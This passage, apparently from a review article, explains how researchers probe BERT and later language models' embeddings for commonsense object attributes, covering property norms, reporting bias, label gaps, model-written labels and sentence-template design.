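# Probing contextual embeddings for commonsense attributes of objects

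## Object attributes, contextual embeddings and probes

Probing contextual embeddings for commonsense attributes tests what a language model has learned about ordinary objects. A language model is a program that learns to predict words by training on a large body of text. It represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. Researchers collect the vectors for words such as *lemon*, *hammer* and *zebra* and check whether a simple classifier can predict, from the vectors alone, that lemons are yellow and zebras have stripes. Much of this research uses BERT, a model that Google released in 2018.

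An attribute, which some papers call a "property" or "feature", is anything true of an object. Psychologists collect attributes by asking people to list what they associate with an object's name, and they call the resulting datasets property norms. Devereux, Tyler and colleagues published the set most relevant to BERT in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (2013). The CSLB norms divide attributes into five categories, and a lemon has attributes in all five.

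| Category | What it covers | Example for a lemon |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | What people can see | is yellow |
| Other perceptual | What people taste, smell, hear or feel | tastes sour |
| Functional | What the object does, or what people do with it | is used in cooking |
| Encyclopedic | Further facts about the object, often abstract ones | grows on trees |
| Taxonomic | The kind of thing it is | is a fruit |

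The borders between the attribute categories are loose. People can see that lemons grow on trees, yet *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code* (Da and Kasai, 2019), the central study of BERT's object attributes, lists growing on trees as encyclopedic. Its functional attributes include breathing as well as chopping. Still, the categories roughly reflect how people learn the attributes. A child learns that lemons are sour by tasting one, but learns that they are fruits mostly from other people. A model trained only on text can learn only from what people say, so it is worth asking how much it picks up about attributes like sourness.

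### Static and contextual vectors

Until about 2018, most language software gave each word a single fixed vector. Word2vec and GloVe are two well-known methods for producing these static word vectors. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) improved the skip-gram version of word2vec, which adjusts a word's vector to better predict nearby words. GloVe starts from a table of how often words occur together. With either method, the vectors for *lemon* and *lime* end up close together because both words appear near *juice*, *peel* and *squeeze*.

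A static vector stays the same whatever the surrounding sentence, so *lemon* has one vector for both the fruit and an unreliable second-hand car. Mikolov and colleagues also pointed out that such vectors ignore word order and represent idioms poorly. For example, combining the meanings of "air" and "Canada" does not give the meaning of "Air Canada".

A contextual embedding is a vector that a model computes for each occurrence of a word from the whole input. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, illustrated this with two sentences, one about a panda dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. A static method gives *dog* the same vector in both sentences, but BERT gives it a different vector in each, and the vectors for a word's occurrences differ more in the higher layers. Ethayarajh also estimated that a single fixed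 vector would account, on average, for less than 5% of the variation among a word's contextual vectors. BERT's vector for *lemon* is therefore defined only for a particular sentence and layer.

### How BERT produces its vectors

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token starts as the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second of two sentences. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token by taking a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the input, to the left and to the right, and transforming the result. In "She squeezed the lemon over the fish", the vector at *lemon* therefore contains information from *squeezed* and *fish*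 after a single layer, and later layers mix in more. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. The larger, BERT Large, has 24 layers, vectors of 1,024 numbers and about 340 million adjustable parameters, or weights. A BERT embedding is the output of one of these layers, usually the last.

The weights come from training on two tasks, neither of which needs human labels. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. For the main task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and has the network predict each of them from its context. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged, so that the network does not become too reliant on a marker that is absent after training. Given "The ___ tasted sour", the network assigns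 a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the missing word.

The other task is to judge whether two sentences are adjacent. In half the pairs, the second sentence follows the first in the source text, and in the other half it is picked at random from elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues start every input with a special token, [CLS] (short for "classification"), and use the last layer's output at that token, the [CLS] vector, to make the judgment. Because this vector draws on the entire input, it became the usual one-vector summary of a sentence. In a footnote, however, they warn that without further training it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, because only the adjacency task has shaped it. This caveat applies to any search for lemons' attributes in the [CLS] vector.

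Neither of BERT's pretraining tasks is specifically about lemons. Any information about lemons in BERT's weights is there because it helped the model fill in a masked word or judge whether one sentence followed another.

### What a probe is

Researchers test whether an embedding encodes an attribute such as "yellow" by training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the embedding. They need a probe because an embedding is a vector of, say, 1,024 numbers, none of which is labelled "yellow". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the general form. A model *f* turns an input *x* into a vector *f<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) at layer *l*, and a probe *g* predicts a property *z* from that vector. Here *x* is a word or a sentence about an object, and *z* is 1 if the attribute applies to the object and 0 if it does not.

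The usual probe for attributes is logistic regression. Writing **h** for the vector, it computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w**·**h** + *b*)</sup>)

where *p* is the estimated probability that the object is yellow, **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in **h**, and *b* is a constant. Training sets **w** and *b* so that *p* comes out near 1 for bananas and canaries and near 0 for limes and bricks. The researcher then applies the probe to an object that it did not meet in training, say the lemon. If the probe does well on many such held-out objects, the vectors contain something that goes with being yellow. A separate probe handles each attribute.

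The model itself stays frozen throughout: its weights do not change, and it only supplies vectors. That is the difference from fine-tuning, the ordinary way to put BERT to work. In fine-tuning, an engineer adds an output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples of the task, so that all 340 million parameters of BERT Large can move. A network fine-tuned to spot yellow things might succeed because of what it learned during the fine-tuning. A logistic regression on BERT Large's vectors has 1,025 adjustable numbers, and whatever it finds it must find in vectors that were already there. (It can still cheat in smaller ways, for instance by latching on to something that merely accompanies the attribute.)

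Belinkov traces probing to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on static word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear classifier probe to compare the layers of a neural network. According to Belinkov, probes, which test for one property at a time, are appealing because the internal vectors are opaque and a score on a large task such as translation gives little information about any one simple property.

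### Reporting bias

Some attributes will probably be harder to find than others because people seldom write down what everyone knows. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term reporting bias for the resulting mismatch between how common things are in the world and how often text mentions them. In one of their examples, people seldom write "a yellow pencil" because pencils are usually yellow, at least in America, but a blue pencil is worth mentioning. For the same reason, text mentions murder more often than breathing.

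They explain the habit partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the rule of conversation that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. They also attribute it to interest, since people write about what they care about, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out trivial facts, even unusual ones.

This directly affects models that learn by filling in blanks, because training rewards them for matching the text. In "She sharpened the ___ pencil", for example, the missing word is more likely to be an unusual colour than a reader's experience of pencils would suggest. Sensory attributes such as colour and taste seem especially affected, since people perceive them directly and have no need to report them.

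Taxonomic attributes are easier to learn from text than colour, even though "a lemon is a fruit" is as obvious as "a lemon is yellow". A word's category shows in the contexts where the word appears. Lemons, limes and oranges all ripen, have peel and get squeezed, so a model can group them without ever seeing a sentence that classifies them. Context is weaker evidence of colour, because limes are green but appear in nearly the same sentences as lemons. Functional attributes probably fall in between, since a recipe that mentions a lemon usually mentions what the cook does with it.

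The effect of reporting bias on encyclopedic attributes is harder to predict. Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary with the kind of writing, and about three quarters of BERT's training text came from an encyclopedia, whose purpose is to state well-known facts. But some encyclopedic attributes are vague, such as being collectible, and an article on lemons or teapots may never mention them.

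Reporting bias reduces the evidence in text but doesn't eliminate it. In another of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, though nobody set out to report it. A text-trained model's knowledge will therefore probably be uneven both across and within the categories, and finding out how uneven requires measurement.

### Three questions and the study that joined them

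Researchers can measure which attributes a probe can read from the vectors. A low score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or that it encodes the knowledge in a form that a simple probe misses or in a layer that the researchers did not examine. Researchers can also test whether extra training on text about the attributes with low probe scores improves the model's performance on commonsense benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions about everyday life used to compare systems.

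Da and Kasai's study is still the reference point because it covered all of this in one paper. They trained probes for the CSLB attributes on GloVe and BERT vectors, compared the five categories, and argued that the low scores reflected real gaps. They then used the list of weak attributes to choose extra training text, and tested the result on MCScript 2.0, a benchmark of short everyday stories with two-choice questions. BERT's vectors scored much better than GloVe's but still captured many attributes poorly, and the targeted text helped on the benchmark only slightly more than the same amount of randomly chosen text. In the same year, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) also used BERT in *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* to examine objects, their properties and the actions that people can perform on them, but did not retrain the model to address the attributes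 it captured poorly.

BERT is very small by the standards of 2026, and findings about it may not hold for its successors, so later tests matter. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colours of objects. In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) came closest to repeating the original design. They froze each model, trained one logistic regression per attribute, and compared GloVe with two newer language models (DeBERTa v3 and Gemma) and with models trained on images. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models for 58 measures of word meaning and use, such as concreteness and the strength of a word's sensory associations. The ten included BERT Large and Qwen3-32B, which is nearly a hundred times its size.

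## Where the attribute labels come from

To train a probe for "is yellow", a researcher needs a list of objects labelled 1 if they are yellow and 0 if they are not. Most researchers take these labels from property norms, which psychologists built mainly to study how people organise conceptual knowledge and how brain damage disrupts it. Some quirks of the norms matter little for that research but a good deal when the norms are used as labels.

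### How people list attributes

The CSLB norms and the older McRae norms, which Ken McRae and three colleagues published in 2005, are especially common in probing studies. Antal and de Almeida (2026) report in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects* that about 725 participants filled in booklets for McRae's team. Each booklet had 20 to 24 nouns with ten blank lines under each, and participants listed as many attributes as they could. The instructions encouraged them to think about each thing's appearance, uses, behaviour and category, as well as background facts about it.

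The CSLB team, Devereux and colleagues, moved the task online. They recruited 123 native speakers of British English and paid them £6 for each session of 30 objects, which took about an hour. Participants saw an object's name, such as *zebra*, chose a relation word from a menu (*is*, *has*, *does*, *made of*, or an ellipsis for anything else), and typed the rest. They did this at least five times per object, and thirty people answered for each object.

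Software then cleaned the raw answers by removing adverbs such as "really", reducing words to their stems and splitting compound answers, so that "has a long neck" also counted as "has a neck". The researchers went over the output by hand, deleting fragments and merging wordings that meant the same thing. According to the Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain's *Property Norms* page, "tastes good", "is delicious" and "is yummy" all became "is tasty" for an apple. Another clue that two wordings were synonyms was that different people had written them, as with "made of cloth" and "made of fabric", which suggested that each person had the same attribute in mind and named it once. Finally, the team matched wordings across objects, so that living in packs and living in groups became one attribute.

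The last step is to drop attributes that too few participants named. The CSLB norms keep an attribute for an object if at least two of the 30 participants named it, while the McRae norms require five. Devereux and colleagues show part of the list for a turtle before the final merging. Twenty-three people wrote that it has a shell, eight that it is green, four that it has flippers and one that it is cold-blooded. On those counts, flippers would pass the CSLB cut-off but fail McRae's, and cold-bloodedness would fail both, although it is true. Merging answers can also change whether an attribute passes. Four people chose *is* from the menu and wrote "endangered", and two others typed the whole phrase after the ellipsis. Merged, these answers total six, which is enough for either set.

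| | McRae norms | CSLB norms |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 541 | 638 |
| Participants | about 725 | 123 |
| Participants per object | 30 | 30 |
| People who must name an attribute | at least 5 | at least 2 |
| Distinct attributes | 2,526 | 2,725 or 5,929 |
| Attributes per object | 13.4 | 16.1 or 35.5 |

The CSLB column has two counts because published counts differ. Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, tested static word vectors against both sets and counted 2,725 CSLB attributes. Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, counted 5,929. The lower figure probably reflects a cut-off of five. At that cut-off, Devereux and colleagues report 14.4 attributes per object for the objects that the two sets share, excluding taxonomic attributes. Including taxonomic attributes would bring the number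 close to 16.1. Two studies that use "the CSLB norms" may therefore be using rather different lists.

The McRae norms included only one flower, *dandelion*, and a probing classifier cannot learn anything general about the attribute "is a flower" from one example. For CSLB, Devereux and colleagues added buttercups, daisies, sunflowers and pansies.

They also compared the two sets on 415 shared objects, using a cut-off of five for both, which gives a rough idea of how repeatable the labels are. The two sets largely agreed on which objects resemble each other (a rank correlation of 0.62 across pairs), but much less on how many attributes each object has (a correlation of 0.35). Some of that difference comes from the procedures, and some from who happened to answer.

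### A count of objects that became a count of attributes

Da and Kasai mistake the number of objects in CSLB for the number of attributes, which can mislead anyone trying to repeat their study. They write that the norms have 638 attributes, and that 597 remain after removing those with two-word names, ambiguous meanings or no GloVe vector. Lucy and Gauthier applied the same three filters and got the same two numbers, but for objects. Devereux and colleagues also report 638 objects.

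Da and Kasai almost certainly mislabelled the figures. The filters make sense for object names, such as the ambiguous *seal*. They make little sense for "made of cotton", one of Da and Kasai's own example attributes, which has three words to begin with. Each probe therefore had about 597 objects to work with, and the number of probes is a separate matter. Lucy and Gauthier kept only the attributes that at least five objects shared, which left 775 probes for CSLB and 267 for McRae. (A similar slip appears in *What do Models Learn From Training on More Than Text?* (2022), which gives the CSLB norms 541 objects, McRae's number.)

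### Five categories with loose borders

Devereux and colleagues leave the taxonomic category, one of the five in CSLB, out of their own analyses because psychologists do not normally regard attributes such as "is furniture" as true semantic features. Da and Kasai keep all five categories, but some of their working definitions fit poorly. They define functional attributes by an object's abilities, yet their example, "is for weddings", does not really describe an ability. They link encyclopedic attributes to abstract common sense and add that these may be the hardest to classify, which is more a prediction about the results than a definition.

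More examples make the borders between categories look less clear. Lucy and Gauthier found that the encyclopedic category includes both "is cold blooded", a biological fact, and "is scary", a human reaction. The functional category includes both "does dive", an action by an animal, and "is hit", an action people perform on an object. Lucy and Gauthier suggest that "has a steering wheel" may be both perceptual and conceptual, because a steering wheel is a visible part of a car but mentioning it also conveys what the car does.

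The two sets of norms also classify some attributes differently. In CSLB, "is for football" is functional, while McRae's comparable attribute, being associated with football games, is encyclopedic. Some attributes to do with swimming, flying and eating are perceptual in McRae and functional in CSLB. McRae's scheme is finer, with separate classes for visual movement, form and colour, and for sound, touch and taste. Hansen and Hebart, who needed to sort attributes from several sources, used six categories, adding a "conceptual" one.

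The way attributes are assigned to categories can change the result of a comparison between those categories. Suppose a model's vectors capture swimming and flying well but colours and shapes badly. The CSLB labels count swimming and flying as functional, so they raise the functional average, and the visual category looks weak. If the researcher classes them as visual movement instead, as McRae's scheme allows, the visual average rises and the functional one falls, even though the model and probes are the same. A large gap between two categories can remain even if several doubtful assignments are changed, but a gap of a few points may be due entirely to how the attributes were assigned.

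Lucy and Gauthier responded by using broader groups in their formal test. They pooled the clearly perceptual attributes, compared them with the functional and taxonomic attributes combined, and excluded the encyclopedic category as too mixed for either group. This is a sensible precaution, though it still counts diving as non-perceptual.

### Attributes that nobody mentioned

Participants list the attributes that come to mind, and researchers then usually treat any attribute they don't list as false. Da and Kasai, for example, label an object-attribute pair 0 if the norms do not list it. As a result, some true attributes are labeled false. Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018) point out in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not* that the CSLB norms list a falcon as a bird but not as an animal.

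Suppose a researcher trains a probe for "is an animal" on every object except the falcon, then applies it to the falcon's vector. The vector resembles those of other animals, so the probe correctly returns a high probability, say 0.95. But the falcon's label in the dataset is 0, so the answer counts as a false positive and lowers the probe's score. A probe that failed to recognise the falcon as an animal would have scored higher.

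One missing label does little harm, but some attributes have hardly any labels at all. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, report that participants produced "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals in the norms. The effect on F1, the score that Da and Kasai use, is easy to work out. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of the true cases that it finds. In terms of counts,

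F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true positives, FP of false positives and FN of false negatives. A perfect probe for breathing would say yes to all 152 animals. If the key has a 1 for six of them and a 0 for everything else, the probe gets 6 true positives, 146 false positives and no false negatives. Its F1 is 12/158, or about 0.08. With complete labels it would be 1.

The wrong labels affect training as well as scoring, because the probe trains on the same labels. Its training data include 146 examples of breathing animals marked as not breathing, so at best it can learn which animals make people think of breath. Da and Kasai list "does breathe" among the functional attributes that BERT's vectors did not fit perfectly, and Misra and colleagues cite Da and Kasai's study among those that treated unlisted attributes as false. The imperfect score for "does breathe" is therefore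 weak evidence that BERT's vectors lack this information.

The attributes with the most missing labels probably tend to be general ones that apply to many objects. Da and Kasai chose norms partly because they contain obvious facts that may be hard to find in text, but the participants seem to leave out obvious facts too, much as writers do. Someone who has written "is a bird" has little reason to add "is an animal", and breathing doesn't distinguish a turtle from a horse.

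Several groups have tried to fix the labels. Misra and colleagues used a version of CSLB they had extended by hand, with 521 objects and 3,645 attributes. Sommerauer and Fokkens asked crowd workers to verify negative examples. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi re-annotated the labels for their study, and Oneata, Elliott and Frank used a denser version of the McRae norms. Antal and de Almeida collected new norms in which 100 people looked at a drawing of each object and answered a separate question about its category. Taxonomic labels therefore no longer depend on who volunteers them, though most people shown a falcon would presumably still answer "bird".

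Even with complete labels, the table would be mostly zeros, because few objects have any given attribute. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,259 object-attribute pairs in the McRae norms, out of a table of 541 objects by 2,526 attributes. About 99.5% of the cells are therefore empty, and this sparsity alone limits how well a probe can score.

### Ratings instead of lists

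Another way to avoid missing labels is to choose the attributes in advance and ask people about each one. Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) did this with 65 dimensions of experience in *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*. They chose dimensions that the brain probably processes in distinguishable ways. These cover the senses, movement, space, time, causes, social life, emotion, drives and attention.

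Binder and colleagues also objected to listed attributes on theoretical grounds. A list might explain *bird* by wings, feathers and a beak, but each of those is a complex concept with its own attributes, which have attributes in turn. They wanted a set of basic components that would not need to be explained by further attributes.

Participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated each word on each dimension from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). For taste, for example, they rated how far they thought of the thing as "having a characteristic or defining taste". They could also answer "not applicable", which counted as 0. In each session, a participant rated one word on all its dimensions. Binder and colleagues discarded the sessions whose ratings correlated too weakly with the word's average, about 7% of the total, and kept about 29 sets of ratings per word. The dataset has 535 words: 434 nouns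 (275 of which name concrete objects), 62 verbs and 39 adjectives.

People supplied the values in nearly every cell of this table, so a missing answer is never counted as a "no". But the ratings lack detail. The colour dimension measures whether a thing has a characteristic colour, not which colour it is, so a lemon and a lime should both score high. For temperature, Binder and colleagues asked separately about hot and cold and kept the higher rating, so something icy and something scalding can get the same score. A researcher could use these ratings to test whether a model's vectors encode that taste is an important attribute of lemons, but not whether they encode sourness. There is also no dimension for being a fruit.

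The 65 dimensions also overlap. The ratings for "pleasant" and "happy" were especially redundant, and a statistical analysis reduced the set to 16 factors that accounted for 81% of the variation. Because the ratings form a scale, researchers usually predict the rating and report a correlation, which is not directly comparable with an F1 score on listed attributes.

### Labels that language models write

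Human labels are expensive. Labeling 638 objects for each of 2,725 attributes would take about 1.7 million judgments, even with only one person judging each pair. Language models can do this cheaply, and researchers have tried using them in place of participants for both ways of collecting labels.

Hansen and Hebart had GPT-3 list attributes for 1,854 objects. Their prompt contained three questions about other objects, with answers from the McRae norms, followed by the question for the new object. They ran it 30 times with different examples to imitate 30 participants. After they filtered out the rarer answers, GPT-3's lists had 67 attributes per object, nearly twice as many as the larger CSLB count.

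As a check, Hansen and Hebart measured how well the overlap between two objects' attributes predicted human judgments of the objects' similarity. On 317 objects that all three lists covered, the correlation was 0.62 for GPT-3's attributes, 0.63 for CSLB's and 0.56 for McRae's. These results are impressive, but they only test each list as a whole. A few false attributes per object would barely affect the similarities, yet each would give some probe a wrong label. Hansen and Hebart also warn that GPT-3 may have mimicked the human answers in its prompt instead of using what it learned in training.

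In *SCRIBE* (October 2026), Kolling, Moussa and colleagues asked four open models (two versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B) to rate words on Binder's dimensions. Each model rated a word on one dimension at a time, using the same 0 to 6 scale, and the researchers averaged the answers. For words presented without a sentence, the averages correlated at 0.77 with Binder's human ratings, higher than any of the four models alone. The mean squared error was 1.07, so the averages were typically off by about one point.

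SCRIBE can also rate a word within a sentence, which the older norms do not do. A knife suggests harm when someone cuts himself with it and much less when he is chopping vegetables. Kolling and colleagues collected ratings from 921 people for 323 pairs of word and attribute. The average human rating was 3.23 without a sentence, 2.67 in sentences meant to weaken the association and 4.23 in sentences meant to strengthen it. The models' averages were lower but shifted in the same directions, from 2.18 without a sentence to 1.58 and 3.54. Their correlation with the human ratings reached 75–81% of the noise ceiling, the highest correlation possible given how much the human raters disagreed. The smaller Llama model, one of the four raters, generated the sentences, so the models may do less well on ordinary text, where the cues are subtler.

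People's judgments shifted in that experiment, which shows that a single label per object is an approximation. This matters especially for contextual embeddings, because they change with the sentence while the label stays fixed.

Kolling and colleagues built SCRIBE to predict brain activity, and brain recordings provide a check that is independent of language models. Using such model-generated ratings as labels for a probe would be riskier, because the test becomes circular. Suppose the labelling model has learned from text that pencils are usually some colour other than yellow, and the model under test has learned the same thing. The probe would then be scored as correct for reproducing the mistake. Its score would measure agreement between the two models, and models trained on similar text can agree because they have the same gaps.

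The danger of using model-written labels is greatest for colour, taste and other perceptual attributes, because reporting bias should distort these most and independent labels are most valuable there. A good overall correlation with human ratings does not rule out the problem, since errors could still be concentrated in a few dimensions. Researchers who use model-written labels therefore need to have people check a sample from each category separately, and to label with a different model from the one they are testing.

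## How an object and an attribute become a vector

BERT computes its vectors from a whole input, so a researcher who wants a vector for a lemon has to choose the text around the word and which of the resulting vectors to use. Da and Kasai include the attribute in that text. Their probe for "is yellow" receives a vector for the sentence "A lemon is yellow." and never one for *lemon* alone.

### Building the sentence

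Da and Kasai wanted sentences that differ in the object and the attribute and in as little else as possible. Joining the two strings would not do, they argue, because some pairs read far more naturally than others. "Shirt made of cotton" is passable English, while "wheel does deflate" is awkward. Their algorithm instead fills a fixed frame:

1. If the attribute begins with "does", delete that word and add an "s" to the next one, so that "does deflate" becomes "deflates".
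2. Choose "A" or "An" as the prefix.
3. If the attribute begins with "made", put the linking word "is" before it. Other attributes get no linking word, since "is yellow" and "has a top" already contain a verb.
4. Use a full stop as the ending.
5. Join prefix, object, linking word, attribute and full stop.

For *shirt* and "made of cotton", the first step changes nothing and the third adds "is", which gives "A shirt is made of cotton." The first step turns "does deflate" into "deflates", so the sentence for *balloon* is "A balloon deflates", with nothing added in the third step.

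The paper's pseudocode has some slips. It chooses the article by checking the first letter of the attribute instead of the object. Neither example shows this error, because "made" and "deflates" both start with consonants, but the lemon sentence would become "An lemon is yellow." CSLB also contains the attribute "does not fly", which the first step would presumably turn into "nots fly". The program that Da and Kasai ran may well have been correct. If it wasn't, it probably did little harm, because all the sentences for one attribute would start with the same article, so the article could not help predict the answer.

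BERT computes many vectors for such a sentence. Da and Kasai keep one, which they call the sequence embedding. They equate it with the [CLS] vector only later, in a different experiment, and do not say which layer it comes from. It would be the last layer under Devlin and colleagues' convention. The probe for "is yellow" therefore uses about 597 vectors, one for each object, each from a sentence ending in "is yellow."

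### The object alone, or the object with the attribute

Lucy and Gauthier, whose procedure Da and Kasai otherwise follow closely, gave their classifier only the object's word vector. Writing **h** for a vector and leaving out the final step that turns the score into a probability, the two designs compute

object alone: **w**·**h**(*lemon*) + *b*

object with attribute: **w**·**h**("A lemon is yellow.") + *b*

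In the first design, the probes for yellow, sour and fruit all use the same vector for *lemon*, so a good score means that the object's vector contains something that correlates with the attribute. In the second design, *lemon* has a different vector for each attribute. BERT's layers have already combined *lemon* with *yellow* before the probe receives the vector, and the combination may reflect how well the two fit together. If it does, the probe only has to separate sentences that BERT represents as plausible from those it doesn't.

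There is good evidence that some language models represent plausibility in a form that simple methods can read. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sentences about events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". They took each model's vector at the final full stop, subtracted the vector for one kind of sentence from the vector for another, and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction in the model's vector space. To classify a new pair, they checked which of its two sentences lay further along that direction. This method worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, and it also worked on datasets with other kinds of impossibility.

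However, the method was reliable only in models with at least two billion parameters. BERT Large is about a sixth of that size, and Lepori and colleagues did not test it. But Da and Kasai's probes have an easier task, because each one covers only one attribute and trains on hundreds of labelled sentences about it. Their scores therefore probably reflect plausibility in part, though this has not been established.

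This would not make the scores spurious. "A lemon is yellow." and "A brick is yellow." have the same form, so any difference in their scores has to come from BERT's weights. But accepting a statement is easier than producing it. Hardly anyone in the CSLB study volunteered that animals breathe, though presumably all the participants would have agreed if asked. Putting the attribute in the input is like asking them. It tests whether BERT can use a fact when a text mentions it, but gives little evidence about whether the fact is part of BERT's vector for the object.

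Using the vector at *lemon* instead of the one at [CLS] would not remove the difficulty if the sentence stayed the same. BERT uses context from both sides of a word, so the vector at *lemon* also depends on *yellow*. In a model that processes text only from left to right, as most current chatbots do, the vector at *lemon* could not depend on a later word.

*Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* used almost the same input in the same year. Forbes, Holtzman and Choi generated sentences such as "An accordion is squishy." and took the [CLS] vector from the last layer. They also tried predicting all of an object's attributes from the object alone, but their models did worse on every measure. They suspect that including the attribute in the input helps because the model can draw on its representations of both words. They found it vital to fine-tune all of BERT, whereas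 Da and Kasai describe no fine-tuning before their probes.

### What the comparison with GloVe compares

Da and Kasai used pretrained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors but do not name the text they were trained on, although Lucy and Gauthier had found that this matters. With GloVe vectors from a large web crawl, functional attributes scored higher on average than perceptual ones, but with vectors from Wikipedia and news they scored far lower than perceptual ones. Da and Kasai also do not state whether the GloVe probe received only the object's vector or also a vector for the attribute. The object's vector alone seems more likely, since that was Lucy and Gauthier's method and Da and Kasai give no rule for combining the words of an attribute such as "made of cotton".

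As it happens, adding the attribute would have made almost no difference. Suppose that the probe for yellow receives GloVe's vector **x** for the object followed by its vector **y** for *yellow*. Its score is

**w**<sub>1</sub>·**x** + (**w**<sub>2</sub>·**y** + *b*)

The part in brackets is the same for every object, because every example for this probe has the same attribute. It therefore adds the same amount to every object's score, which the probe's intercept can already do. As a result, a separate logistic regression for each attribute cannot use the attribute's static vector to tell lemons from bricks. BERT's layers let *lemon* change the effect of *yellow*, so its vector for the sentence is not a sum of this kind.

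On either reading, the comparison is uneven because BERT differs from GloVe in its training method, training text and vector length, and also in processing the object and attribute together. Part of BERT's large advantage in Da and Kasai's results may come from this joint processing rather than from better representations of objects such as lemons.

A fairer test gives both methods only the object. Li, Bouraoui and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with BERT Large in *Modelling General Properties of Nouns by Selectively Averaging Contextualised Embeddings*, using 635 CSLB objects and the 395 attributes that had at least ten positive examples. They collected up to 500 Wikipedia sentences for each noun, averaged BERT's vectors for the noun over those sentences, and trained a linear classifier for each attribute.

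| Vector for the object | F1 on CSLB attributes (%) |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 31.8 |
| Word2vec (skip-gram) | 39.9 |
| BERT, input vector before the first layer | 41.4 |
| BERT, last layer, averaged over sentences | 45.9 |
| BERT, best single layer, averaged over sentences | 49.9 |
| BERT, noun masked, unusual sentences removed | 50.9 |

BERT still performs best, so its advantage does not depend on access to the attribute. But its last layer beats the better static method by only six points. These figures are not comparable with Da and Kasai's fit scores, because Li and colleagues used a different classifier and test sets with five negative examples for every positive one. The order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps between them.

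### Giving the object a context

A researcher who leaves the attribute out still has to give BERT some input. The simplest is the word alone, which is unusual input for a model trained on running text but still carries some information about meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, into 200 clusters. These are the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer mixes in context. Of the clusters, 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including clusters for clothing, body parts and smells. BERT's input vectors scored 41.4 on CSLB, which fits this finding.

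Even so, context helps. *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics* (Vulić, Ponti and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of extracting word vectors from the smaller BERT in six languages, on tasks such as judging how similar two words are. Averaging a word's vectors over ten sentences worked better than encoding the word alone, and averaging over a hundred was only slightly better than over ten.

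Averaging over natural sentences is a problem for commonsense research because the averaged vector can mix facts from the sentences with facts from BERT's weights. Some of the 500 sentences about lemons may mention that they are yellow or sour, and BERT's vector for *lemon* can pick this up from the neighbouring words. Li and colleagues go further by replacing the noun with BERT's blank marker and reading the vector there. For the sentence "___ are a popular fruit consumed worldwide", that vector can contain only what the sentence reveals about the missing word. They also removed sentences that seemed to reveal something peculiar to one word, such as a mention of *Mary Had a Little Lamb*. The resulting vectors had the best score in the table, but that score reflects how well BERT interprets text about an object more than what it has stored about the object.

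A fixed template avoids this problem by placing every word in the same neutral sentence, whose other words contain no facts about any object.

A smaller difficulty is that BERT splits words outside its vocabulary into pieces and computes a vector for each piece. Researchers usually average these vectors, but the average can reflect spelling. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the nearest neighbours of *saint* included words that merely contained the piece "st". The blank marker avoids this problem because it is a single token however long the missing word is. [CLS] also avoids it, which is part of its appeal.

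### Fifty-eight features in ten models

The most thorough comparison of these choices is Tikhomirova and Wulff's January 2026 study. They took 58 features of 9,966 words, about half of them nouns, from a collection of psychological datasets. Most of the features are human ratings or measures of how people perform with the words, such as concreteness, pleasantness, the age at which people learn a word, how strongly they experience its referent through each sense, and how quickly they recognise it. Word frequency is also included.

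Five of the ten models are of BERT's type and read in both directions: BERT Large, RoBERTa Large, DeBERTa-v3 Large, BGE-M3 and Jina-v3. The other five read from left to right and are much larger: Mistral-24B, Phi-4, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted each word's vector at every layer in three ways:

- from the word alone
- from the template "What is the meaning of the word [word]?"
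- as an average over 50 sentences drawn at random from web text

They always read the word's own tokens, averaging the pieces of split words.

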